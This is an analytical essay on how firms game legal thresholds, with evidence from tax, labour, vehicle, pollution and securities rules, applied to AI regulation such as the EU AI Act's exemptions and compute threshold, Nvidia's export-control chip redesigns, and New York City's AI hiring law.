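Taxpayers have long planned around legal lines. *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (Weisbach, 1999) describes how the United States used to distinguish corporations, whose profits it taxed twice, from partnerships, whose profits it taxed once. For many businesses, the classification depended on four factors, including whether the business had an unlimited life.

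Businesses learned to manipulate all four factors of the test. A business didn't have an unlimited life if, for example, a member's death or bankruptcy would dissolve it. The members could adopt such a provision and also agree not to let the dissolution happen, so the business could go on indefinitely and still count as a partnership. The test raised little extra tax, but businesses spent heavily on lawyers, accountants and altered structures. Using four factors rather than one didn't prevent the manipulation, because a business could satisfy them on paper.

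In the 1990s, the Treasury moved the line. Roughly, a business now counts as a corporation if its shares trade publicly, and most others can choose to be taxed as partnerships. Public trading is harder to give up, because a business that wants to raise money from the public has few good alternatives. But international companies used the choice to have the same business treated as a corporation abroad and a partnership at home, and the government may have lost more revenue than it expected.

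Weisbach argues that transactions just on either side of a line tend to be substitutes, so people switch to the one with the lower tax. A line does the least damage where switching would mean giving up something valuable. *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (2000), Weisbach's formal model of the problem, assumes that policymakers can move a boundary but can't abolish the categories. The Commission is in a similar position when it interprets the AI Act's exemption for editing.

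Editing and generation are now very close substitutes. Suppose a press officer wants a 300-word statement cut to 150 words. If the officer asks an AI tool to summarise it, the output needs a mark in the EU. If the officer instead asks the tool to "tighten the wording" until the text is short enough, a series of edits that each look minor may produce almost the same result. Switching takes the officer a few seconds, and the provider can encourage it by renaming a button.

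Weisbach criticises officials who try to solve such problems by searching for the essential meaning of words like "debt" or "corporation". Searching for the true meaning of "editing" would probably work no better. It makes more sense to base the rule on something users can't easily replace. Someone who wants the public to believe that a minister resigned on air needs a convincing imitation of that minister. If a realistic imitation of a real person triggers the rule, users can't avoid it by changing the editing technique.

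The comparison with tax has limits. Weisbach is mostly concerned with distinctions that have little purpose of their own, so little is lost by moving them to wherever they cause the least avoidance. The AI line is supposed to protect people from deception and bad decisions, so even a line that nobody avoids is useless if it doesn't cover those harms.

Simple lines may also have to become more complicated over time. Kaplow (1997) observes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that people devise schemes to get around simple commands, so some complexity may be unavoidable. For example, if California's providers started recolouring news photographs to disguise what happened, legislators might have to add conditions to the exemption for colour changes.

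### What happens at the line?

The reward for gaming a line depends on how much changes when a firm crosses it. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls a legal relationship smooth if a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. It is bumpy if a small change in the input can have a large effect. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, gives the example of a tiny increase in culpability leading to a far longer punishment. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, describe similar jumps in taxation.

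Under the EU's computation threshold, a small difference in training computation can make a large difference in a provider's duties. A general-purpose model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP falls below the threshold. One trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, only 2% more, is presumed to have systemic risk, so its provider faces the heavier set of duties.

How precisely a law is worded doesn't determine whether its effects change gradually or abruptly. An income tax can state its rates exactly and still rise gradually, but the vague phrase "materially influencing" a decision has an abrupt result. Once the high-risk duties apply, the provider of a recruitment tool that narrowly misses the exemption will have all of them, while the provider of one that narrowly qualifies will have to do little more than document its reasoning and register. Replacing a rule with a standard therefore doesn't remove the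 incentive to qualify for the lighter duties, but it does make it harder for providers to tell whether they qualify.

In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2020) complains that scholars often argue about how to classify conduct without saying what should follow from the classification. The same problem arises when people ask whether colourising a photograph "substantially alters" it. Marking doubtful cases does little harm if the only consequence is a hidden mark that costs almost nothing, but a mistake is more serious if it results in a visible label that leads a platform to show the photograph to fewer people. This is a good reason for the EU to use different tests for marks and labels.

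Kolber argues that errors in drawing the line do less harm under smoother laws. If duties increased gradually with training computation, it would matter less whether 10^25 was exactly right. But a gradual law gives every developer it covers a small reason to change its plans, whereas an abrupt one gives a strong reason to the few near the threshold. A gradual law also requires a quantity that regulators can measure along the whole scale, such as training computation. No comparable unit exists for changes in meaning.

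### Classifying the AI triggers

Despite its name, the EU exemption for "standard editing" isn't a standard because it contains that word, which here just means "ordinary". It is a standard because the Act leaves its content for later. The same is true of "materially influencing" a decision, although the four conditions in Article 6(3) narrow it. The limit of 10^25 FLOP is a rule. The cost comparison supports these choices to different degrees:

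| Wording | How often must someone apply it? | What does a mistake affect? | Form that the costs favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Standard editing" | For each output, or each kind of output | Usually one text or picture | Rule, unless gaming is common |
| "Materially influencing" a decision | Once per system, and again after major changes | Everyone the system assesses | Standard |
| 10^25 FLOP | Once per large model | Potentially the whole public | Rule for a first check, standard for the final answer |

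The vague wording on editing is therefore a little surprising. The difficulty of reaching agreement may partly explain it. Diver expects large groups of legislators with different values to prefer open-ended formulas, because these leave them less to agree on. The AI Act needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, which would have found it much harder to agree on how to treat colourisation than on the word "standard".

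A standard is easier to justify for tools used in decisions, because a provider can afford to carefully assess a recruitment tool that will evaluate 100,000 people. New York City instead chose a more precise rule, defining the vague phrase in its law mainly by the weight an employer gives the AI score. In Diver's terms, this made the law more transparent but less congruent, because a score with a low weight can still decide the order of candidates.

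Few companies train models large enough to meet the computation threshold, so a large number of cases can't justify it. Diver observes that authorities tend to use less precise criteria for rare and important decisions, such as whether to let a new competitor into a market. A numerical threshold still makes sense because it can avoid an expensive capability test for each model. If it saved €1 million per model, the first model would more than cover €800,000 in drafting costs. The AI Act also limits the damage from mistakes, because the number doesn't conclusively determine a model's classification.

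### Worked examples turn part of a standard into a rule

The Commission's guidelines explain the editing exemption and also turn part of it into a set of small rules. "Translation needs no mark" works like a rule under Kaplow's test of timing, because providers know the answer before they translate anything. An edit on neither list still falls under the general test, which is a standard.

The examples have some of the faults of rules, since they treat good and bad translations the same, as they do faithful and misleading summaries. They also provide less certainty than a statute, because a provider that relies on non-binding guidelines could still lose in court.

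Authorities have other ways to settle a question in advance. Givati (2014), in *Walking a Fine Line*, lists four instruments that tax authorities use to draw lines: rulemaking, adjudication, licensing and private letter rulings. In a private letter ruling, the authority answers one taxpayer's question about a particular transaction. A similar ruling could help the provider of an editing tool that doesn't resemble any of the Commission's examples. But it would take officials' time, and competitors would learn nothing from it unless the authority published it.

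Examples can also show companies how to stay just outside the stricter rules. The FDA is stricter about software that predicts cardiovascular events over the next 24 hours than about similar software that predicts them over a longer period. A company might change "24 hours" to "48 hours" on the screen without changing the algorithm. But the legal test is still whether clinicians can independently review the recommendation, and the FDA could decide that the longer period makes no real difference.

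## How do firms respond to legal thresholds outside AI?

When crossing a legal threshold is expensive, many firms end up just short of it. It is harder to tell whether they have changed what they do or only what they report. The best evidence comes from employment, car, pollution and securities laws, where researchers can compare a number for each firm or product with the threshold.

Most of these thresholds are what economists call notches, because legal costs jump there. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes notches from kinks, where costs don't jump but start rising at a different rate. A higher tax rate on income above €50,000 creates a kink, because someone who earns one euro over the threshold pays only a few extra cents. A €1,000 fee for everyone who earns more than €50,000 creates a notch, because earning that one extra euro triggers the whole fee.

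Suppose a company with 49 employees could earn an extra €5,000 a year from each person it adds, but having 50 or more employees brings duties that cost €30,000 a year. The company would lose money by hiring up to five people, break even by hiring six, and gain only by hiring seven or more. If many companies are in this position, more of them will have 49 employees, and fewer will have slightly more than 49, than if the threshold didn't exist.

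### Counting the firms below the line

Bunching is an excess of firms or products just on the favourable side of a threshold. To measure it, researchers estimate how many firms there would be at each size without the law, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes further from the threshold. They then count how many more firms there are just below the threshold than the estimate predicts.

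Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms at each of 47, 48 and 49 employees, and the researchers find 110, 130 and 190. The excess is:

(110 − 100) + (130 − 100) + (190 − 100) = 130 firms

At one size, there are 1.3 times as many firms as expected. If these firms would otherwise have been larger, there should also be fewer firms than expected above the threshold.

The result depends heavily on the curve. If the curve predicted 110 firms at each size, the excess would be 100 firms, or only about 0.9 times the expected number. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so the most convincing studies also check their results against other evidence, such as data from before the law or a threshold that moved.

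### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy targets get easier in steps as cars get heavier, so a manufacturer whose car is slightly too light for the next step can get an easier target by adding weight. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied the cars on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,200 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars by weight into 10-kilogram groups and found more than twice as many cars in the group at each step as in the surrounding groups.

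When the government moved the steps, the peaks moved too, which is hard to explain except as a response to the law. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of the cars heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars use more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. By a rough calculation, the added danger costs around $1 billion a year.

These manufacturers clearly gamed the threshold, without needing to make a false statement. They physically changed their cars, but in a way that worked against the law's purpose. The law made this possible by tying the target to weight, which manufacturers could increase without saving any fuel.

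*Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that American carmakers were similarly precise, adjusting fuel-economy ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment under the Gas Guzzler Tax, a federal tax on inefficient cars, and on mandatory fuel-economy labels. If cars with slightly better ratings do use less fuel, this response at least goes in the direction the law intended.

### The French peak at 49 employees

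French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of these duties. Its main analysis covers about 200,000 manufacturing firms. The number of firms was unusually high from about 46 employees, peaked at 49 and fell sharply at 50. There were also fewer much larger firms than expected.

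From this pattern, they inferred that the duties cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, the economy loses 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages can fall freely to absorb the cost. When wages can't fall, the loss is larger because more people become unemployed.

However, the headcounts came from employers' tax returns. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculated them from the records employers send to the social security system about each worker, and the peak at 49 disappeared.

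The mismatches followed a pattern that wouldn't come from random errors in the payroll records, which could also have blurred a genuine peak. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to report one too few, firms with 51 to report two too few, and so on. Some firms more than 20 employees above the threshold still reported 49. There were no matching spikes in over-reporting.

Employers risked little by giving a false number, because the headcount generally doesn't affect their taxes and the tax authority doesn't check it. Under-reporting apparently helped them avoid labour-law duties, even though those duties legally depend on a different, full-time-equivalent count. The share of firms that had a works council, or had at least organised an election for one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* headcount reached 50, but not when the full-time-equivalent count did. A firm that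 has 60 full-time employees, declares 49 and never holds an election is failing to comply with the law rather than gaming the threshold.

Garicano and colleagues had already noticed that the jump was weaker in payroll data. They suggested this was probably because the French statistical office's calculation of full-time equivalents left out almost a quarter of jobs. Their cost estimate was similar with payroll data, because it relies mainly on the shortage of larger firms rather than on the peak. But Askenazy and colleagues built their own measure, which included many of the missing jobs, and still found no jump at 50. Askenazy and colleagues have the stronger evidence on the peak, but the true cost of the duties remains uncertain. A calculation that assumes firms comply can greatly overstate the cost if many don't.

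The estimates helped to justify a 2019 law that softened how the thresholds apply. The law relaxed duties that many firms had apparently been ignoring.

### Three responses that look the same

A peak below a threshold can result from real change, false reporting or relabelling, which means moving the same activity into a different legal category. Suppose a French company with 55 employees wants to declare only 49:

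| Response | Declared employees | Employees in payroll records | People doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change: six employees leave and nobody replaces them | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| False reporting: the company leaves six people off the form | 49 | 55 | 55 |
| Relabelling: six agency workers replace six employees | 49 | 49 | 55 |

Tax returns show 49 employees whether a company shrank, misreported its headcount or switched to agency workers. Payroll records expose the false report but not the switch, because agency workers are on the agency's payroll. French labour law counts many agency workers, so the company may still have the legal duties, but an inspector would have to check the workplace or the contracts to find out. The payroll data show no visible peak at 49, which suggests that neither shrinking nor switching to agency workers was common enough to create one.

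### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The clearest evidence distinguishing real change from false reporting comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there must file a yearly environmental audit, and traditionally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's regulator and 473 plants. The researchers had independent engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.

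Under the traditional system, the two sets of readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, were very different:

| Reading | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

The engineers' readings rule out two explanations for the auditors' figures: that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply, and that the state had set a limit most plants could barely meet. Many auditors probably measured nothing, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one would have cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Auditors reported readings just below the limit even for some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing an unremarkable number was cheaper than documenting a very good one.

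For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so a plant could no longer reward a favourable report with more work. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the traditional system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

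The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants made cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Better reporting therefore reduced pollution even though the limits stayed the same.

The reforms came as a package, so Duflo and colleagues couldn't show how much each part contributed. Some false reporting also continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' checks. Each year, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit, some because they disputed that the requirement covered them. The new system had no clear effect on that share, which suggests that better auditing does little about firms that say the law doesn't apply to them.

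### Where firms barely bunch

Some US securities rules apply only to companies whose public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, exceeds a threshold such as $75 million. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* looked for companies bunching just below that threshold before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts. It found no bunching from 1993 to 2002, a modest amount from 2003 to 2009, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. The study concludes that these results cast some doubt on claims that the rules are very burdensome.

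By contrast, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found significant bunching around several thresholds and estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value in total. They compared the distribution of company sizes with that in the years before each rule, according to Columbia Business School. Even with this higher estimate, they found that regulation explains only a small part of the decline in the number of public companies.

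Bunching depends on the cost of avoiding a rule as well as the cost of complying with it. Suppose a rule costs each company $1 million. If keeping its float below the threshold would cost each company $1.2 million, companies will accept the rule and there will be no bunching. If avoidance costs only $50,000, even a cheap rule could produce a large peak. According to the study of the $75 million threshold, researchers can't observe what it costs to manage a company's float. A company can influence its float by changing its mix of debt and shares, but the share price moves every day, so it can't hit $74 million as precisely as a manufacturer can choose a car's weight.

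Firms may also avoid a law in ways that don't involve its threshold. The US Clean Air Act restricts industry in counties with too much pollution, but exempts sufficiently small firms. Ito and Sallee cite earlier research that found firms moved to less regulated counties, but found no evidence that they manipulated their size. Someone who looked only for a cluster of firms just below the size limit would have concluded that firms weren't responding to the law.

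Firms' responses to a threshold can also be hard to detect when firms can't control their size exactly. If firms aim for 49 employees but end up with anywhere from 44 to 52, the cluster expected at 49 spreads out and may look like ordinary variation. Anagol, Davids and Lockwood show in simulations that standard methods can then underestimate how strongly people respond and make the estimate look more certain than it is.

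Most of these methods also assume that people understand the law. Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025) question that assumption for taxes in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, and the French data show signs of the same problem. The share of firms with a works council rose at 50 declared employees and again at 51, perhaps because some employers thought the duty began at 51 employees instead of 50.

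### What carries over to AI law

Of these cases, the Japanese cars are the closest parallel to laws that exempt AI tools when a human reviews the output. A company can add a reviewer who approves nearly everything, just as a manufacturer can add weight to a car. Both changes are real and may earn lighter treatment without reducing the harm.

Changing a product's description should be easier than redesigning a car, since a supplier can replace "ranks candidates" with "organises applications" on its website in an afternoon. Firms can also contest whether a law covers them, as the Gujarat plants did when they disputed their eligibility, as well as what it requires of them. But none of these studies measured how often companies relabel a product to avoid a law, so they don't show how common it would be for AI. Descriptions are also advertising, so a supplier that stops saying its software ranks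 candidates may lose customers who want a ranking.

If AI companies did relabel their products, bunching would not reveal it, because there is no scale from "assistive" to "generative" on which products could cluster just below a threshold, as firms do at 49 employees. An authority would see only that many suppliers call their products assistive, some of them correctly.

A few AI rules use numerical thresholds. One is the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but far too few models come near it for this method to work. If researchers expected two models just below the line and found four, the difference could easily be chance. The Code of Practice's 200-token minimum for watermarking text is more promising, because a popular chatbot writes millions of texts and an unusual number just under 200 tokens would stand out. However, generally only the chatbot's provider has those data.

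The Gujarat results also give a reason to be wary of the AI Act's exemption for systems that don't materially influence decisions, because providers make the initial assessment of their own systems. A provider has at least as much reason to reach a favourable answer as an auditor it pays. But random checks would be harder to interpret than they were in Gujarat, where two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. Competent lawyers can honestly disagree about whether a CV summary influences a hiring decision, so an authority's disagreement with a provider's assessment wouldn't by itself show that the provider had been dishonest.

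## Have firms gamed thresholds in AI regulation?

The clearest case of threshold gaming in AI regulation involves chips. After the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia slowed one feature of its chips so that the restrictions didn't cover them, and said so openly. The evidence about AI software is weaker. Many employers have decided that New York City's hiring law doesn't cover them, but outsiders can't tell how many are right.

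### Slower links, same processor

The US Commerce Department released its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main test had two parts. One was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and the other was processing power. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* gives the limits as 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,800, where

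score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800.

The controls applied only to chips that reached both limits, so a manufacturer could avoid them by lowering either one, and Nvidia lowered the interconnect speed. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reported that in November 2022 Nvidia began selling the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the interconnect cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made the H800 by cutting the interconnect speed of its newer H100 by about half, but it declined to disclose exactly how the two chips differ.

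Slowing the interconnect hurt performance less than slowing the processor would have, because a chip spends only part of its time waiting for data from other chips. Suppose each training step takes 90 milliseconds of calculation and 10 milliseconds of waiting. If the interconnect is a third slower, the wait grows to 15 milliseconds and the step takes 5% longer. If the processor is a third slower, the calculation grows to 135 milliseconds and the step takes 45% longer. The H100 was also so far above the limit on processing power that Nvidia would have had to cut the chip's processing power by about 70% to comply.

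SemiAnalysis says that chips altered in this way performed almost identically to the originals in actual AI applications, and that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. Nvidia therefore continued the activity being regulated, supplying China with chips for advanced AI, much as before.

Nvidia didn't hide any of this. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* reports that Nvidia told Reuters the A800 met the US government's "clear test". A numerical limit defines what companies may sell, and staying within it is a good defence against a charge of breaking the law. But a company can game a threshold without being dishonest, and the government's next step suggests that it had not meant to allow these chips.

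### The 2023 rule and the H20

In October 2023 the government removed interconnect speed from the test, as the National Law Review explains. The A800 and H800 still had their full processing power, so they now needed a licence, about a year after the A800 went on sale. The change also covered other companies' chips, including Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X, according to SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's response to the first rule contributed to a broader one that also restricted its competitors.

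According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government also meant the changes to counter the use of many smaller chips in place of one restricted chip. The 2023 rule therefore also considers performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area of the chip. If a manufacturer replaces a chip that scores 6,000 with three that score 2,000 each, all three are below 4,800. But each also has a third of the area, so their density is the same as the original's and a limit on density can still cover them.

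A manufacturer can lower density by leaving part of a large chip unused, much as Japanese carmakers added weight to qualify for easier fuel-economy targets. But this wastes expensive silicon and doesn't help the chip meet the limit on total processing power.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* describes Nvidia's next design, the H20. This time Nvidia had to reduce processing power. The H20 performs about 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the 2023 rule's lower limits began.

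However, Nvidia could keep the H20's memory and interconnect fast, because the new limits didn't cover either. When a model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic. The H20 was therefore much worse than the H100 for training models but still useful for running them. Selling the H20 was largely a real change of conduct if the limits were meant to slow down training in China, but closer to gaming if they were meant to limit China's use of advanced AI in general.

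The government itself seemed undecided about this. It halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### Chip exports in late 2026

Since January 2026, Nvidia has been able to apply for licences to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The US government considers each application individually, subject to security conditions. A company that can get a licence for a powerful chip has less reason to design a weaker one that stays just below the thresholds.

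Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Kress didn't explain why, so we can't infer from the halt how Nvidia responds to thresholds.

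Chinese customers could also respond to the controls without any change to the chips. A company that couldn't legally buy a restricted chip could rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Renting gave the company much the same computing power. By mid-November 2026 the US had tightened its controls to prevent this, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). But companies also rent computing power for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding the cost of a data centre, so a rental contract alone doesn't show that the customer wanted to get around the controls.

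### Null compliance in New York City

Whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers an employer depends on how much weight the employer gives an AI tool's output. Only the employer knows this, whereas anyone can compare a chip's specifications with a legal limit. Covered employers must publish a yearly bias audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for these documents in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

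These numbers are low, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. Suppose three companies have no audit on their websites. The first uses no AI in hiring. The second uses an AI score but gives more weight to the interview, so the law doesn't apply. The third rejects applicants mainly because of their scores and ignores the law. A job seeker who visits the three websites can't tell which company is breaking the law.

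Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator can't find evidence that an employer complied, but also can't conclude that it didn't, because the investigator doesn't know whether the law applies. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, including that the employer has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, sent the notice by email, or put the audit somewhere hard to find.

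The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is consistent with widespread self-exclusion, but also with most of these employers not using such tools. Employers with a good answer may also have been more willing to reply.

A later search found more audits but left the same uncertainty. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits up to November 2024. They found 116 in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. But much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two percentages doesn't measure non-compliance.

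### How employers decided that the law didn't apply

Lawyers and auditors who advised employers provide more direct evidence. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, published two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black quotes Paul White, an auditor of workforce practices, who said several clients had put their audits aside once the city adopted its narrow definition in April 2023. The clients' explanation was that humans were involved enough in their decisions. Fleischer-Black also cites a lawyer who had heard from organisations that considered their tools "not sufficiently determinative" to need an audit.

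Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, found the same pattern in interviews with 17 auditors and other experts. They concluded that the definition became so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt. One interviewee said it "creates huge loopholes".

These accounts show that the definition affected what employers did, but not that employers gamed it. A client that had always given interviews the most weight could drop its audit in April 2023 without changing how it hired, because the city had just said that the law didn't cover such employers. A company would be gaming the definition if it lowered the score's official weight from 60% to 45% while its recruiters went on choosing the same people from the top of the list. Nobody has to publish those weights, so outsiders can't tell the two cases apart.

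Some employers may simply have misunderstood the law. Fleischer-Black quotes a lawyer who says that recruiters often won't look at all of the lowest-ranked applications. Another argues that an employer whose tool leaves only 30 CVs for people to read has arguably relied on the tool alone to reject the rest, so the law applies. An employer in that position that publishes nothing is breaking the law, even if it sincerely believes that its recruiters make the decisions.

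Groves and colleagues also attribute the narrow definition to industry lobbying. Lobbying differs from gaming because a company that lobbies tries to change the threshold instead of adjusting its conduct to avoid it. But it can have the same result for job applicants. During the city's consultation, civil society groups warned that the phrase "substantially assist" would let employers declare that the law didn't apply to them.

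A few employers did change their conduct. One told Wright and colleagues that it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools, although the city hadn't yet brought any enforcement action. These employers have no audit to publish, so they look the same in the data as employers that ignored the law.

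Some evidence also points to plain non-compliance. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Those clients had a strong motive, because a published audit with poor results could help applicants sue for discrimination, even though the law itself sets no minimum standard of fairness. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

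### What the Comptroller's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

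All 32 companies had published audits, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so the 17 problems are not evidence that employers wrongly excluded themselves. The problems concerned matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and where companies had posted the results. Neither review covered the much larger group of employers that had published nothing.

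This method of enforcement gives employers a reason not to publish audits. If the city reviews only companies that have published one, an employer that complies imperfectly is more likely to be criticized than one that decides the law doesn't apply to it.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But so few complaints reached it, and it did so little active investigation, that it was unlikely to see any. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the city council that the department wasn't expert in AI or discrimination and took an "education-first approach". The department later agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

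Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (17 November 2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026. A contested case would be valuable because the department would have to establish how much weight an employer actually gave a tool.

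### Reviewers, assistants and computation

There are hints from New York that some human reviewers are nominal, meaning their approval changes little. The employers that dropped their audits relied on human involvement, and at least one lawyer doubted that recruiters look at every application. But these are the impressions of a few advisers who saw only their own clients. Showing that a reviewer is nominal would require records of how long they spent on each case and how often they departed from the AI output.

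Some companies' descriptions of their tools also hint at gaming. Wright and colleagues found an employer that published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't the kind the law covers. Other employers told job seekers that they didn't rely *solely* on such tools, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law. But a cautious legal department might write either statement to limit the company's liability. To show gaming, a researcher would have to find that a supplier had changed a product's description in response to a law without changing the product.

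For many AI products, firms have had little legal reason to game thresholds so far, because neither California's privacy regulations on automated decisions nor the EU's high-risk duties bind companies yet. Suppliers may already be preparing, but they could also be calling a product an "assistant" because customers like the name. Yew and colleagues looked for threshold gaming under the AI Act in 2025 and found little documentation of it.

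A reported figure just below 10^25 operations would be weak evidence that a developer gamed a computation threshold, because a real change can produce the same number. Internal plans showing that the developer intended a larger training run and shortened it after legal advice would be much better evidence that it was responding to the law.

### How strong is the evidence?

Showing that a firm gamed a threshold requires evidence that the firm responded to the threshold and that the regulated activity stayed much the same. The cases differ on both points.

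| Case | Did firms respond to the line? | Did the activity stay the same? | Strength of the evidence for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 chips | Yes, Nvidia said so | Largely | Strong |
| H20 chip | Yes | For running models more than for training them | Strong for redesign, mixed for gaming |
| New York hiring tools | Some employers dropped audits after the definition changed | Unknown | Plausible but unproved |
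| Human review and product descriptions elsewhere | Possibly | Unknown | Weak |
| EU marking rules | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | None yet |

The EU's marking duty has applied to older generative systems only since 2 December 2026. Low labelling rates on social media before then aren't evidence of gaming, especially as platforms often failed to label files that carried a readable mark. A provider that leaves an output unmarked may also have misunderstood the guidelines, which are less than five months old and don't make clear how to treat a change of tone.

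The chip case is well documented partly because chips are easy to study. Nvidia sells a small number of products with measurable features, and it told customers and reporters why it had changed them. An employer that adjusts the weight of an AI score leaves no public trace. The shortage of proven cases therefore doesn't show that gaming is rare among companies that make or use AI software. Nvidia's conduct doesn't show that it is common either, since few of those companies stand to lose billions of dollars in sales if a rule covers them.

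## Which legal designs make a trigger harder to game?

Legislators can't write a line that no firm will try to game, but they can change how much a firm gains by trying. A firm that cares only about money will game the line when

redesign cost + (chance of detection × penalty) < cost of complying

The redesign cost includes everything the firm gives up to reach the side of the line with lighter duties, from lawyers' fees to lost sales. "Detection" means that an authority notices the product and rules that the duties apply. The penalty includes the fine and any other resulting loss.

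Suppose a supplier of recruitment software would have to spend €400,000 to meet the high-risk duties. It could instead try to avoid them by rewriting its menus and product pages for €50,000, with a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of €1 million. Gaming would then cost 50,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = €150,000 on average, which is less than the cost of complying, so the supplier would game the rule. If the chance of detection were 40%, gaming would cost €450,000 on average and the supplier would comply. It would also comply if detection stayed at 10% but legislators cut the cost of the duties just above the line to €100,000.

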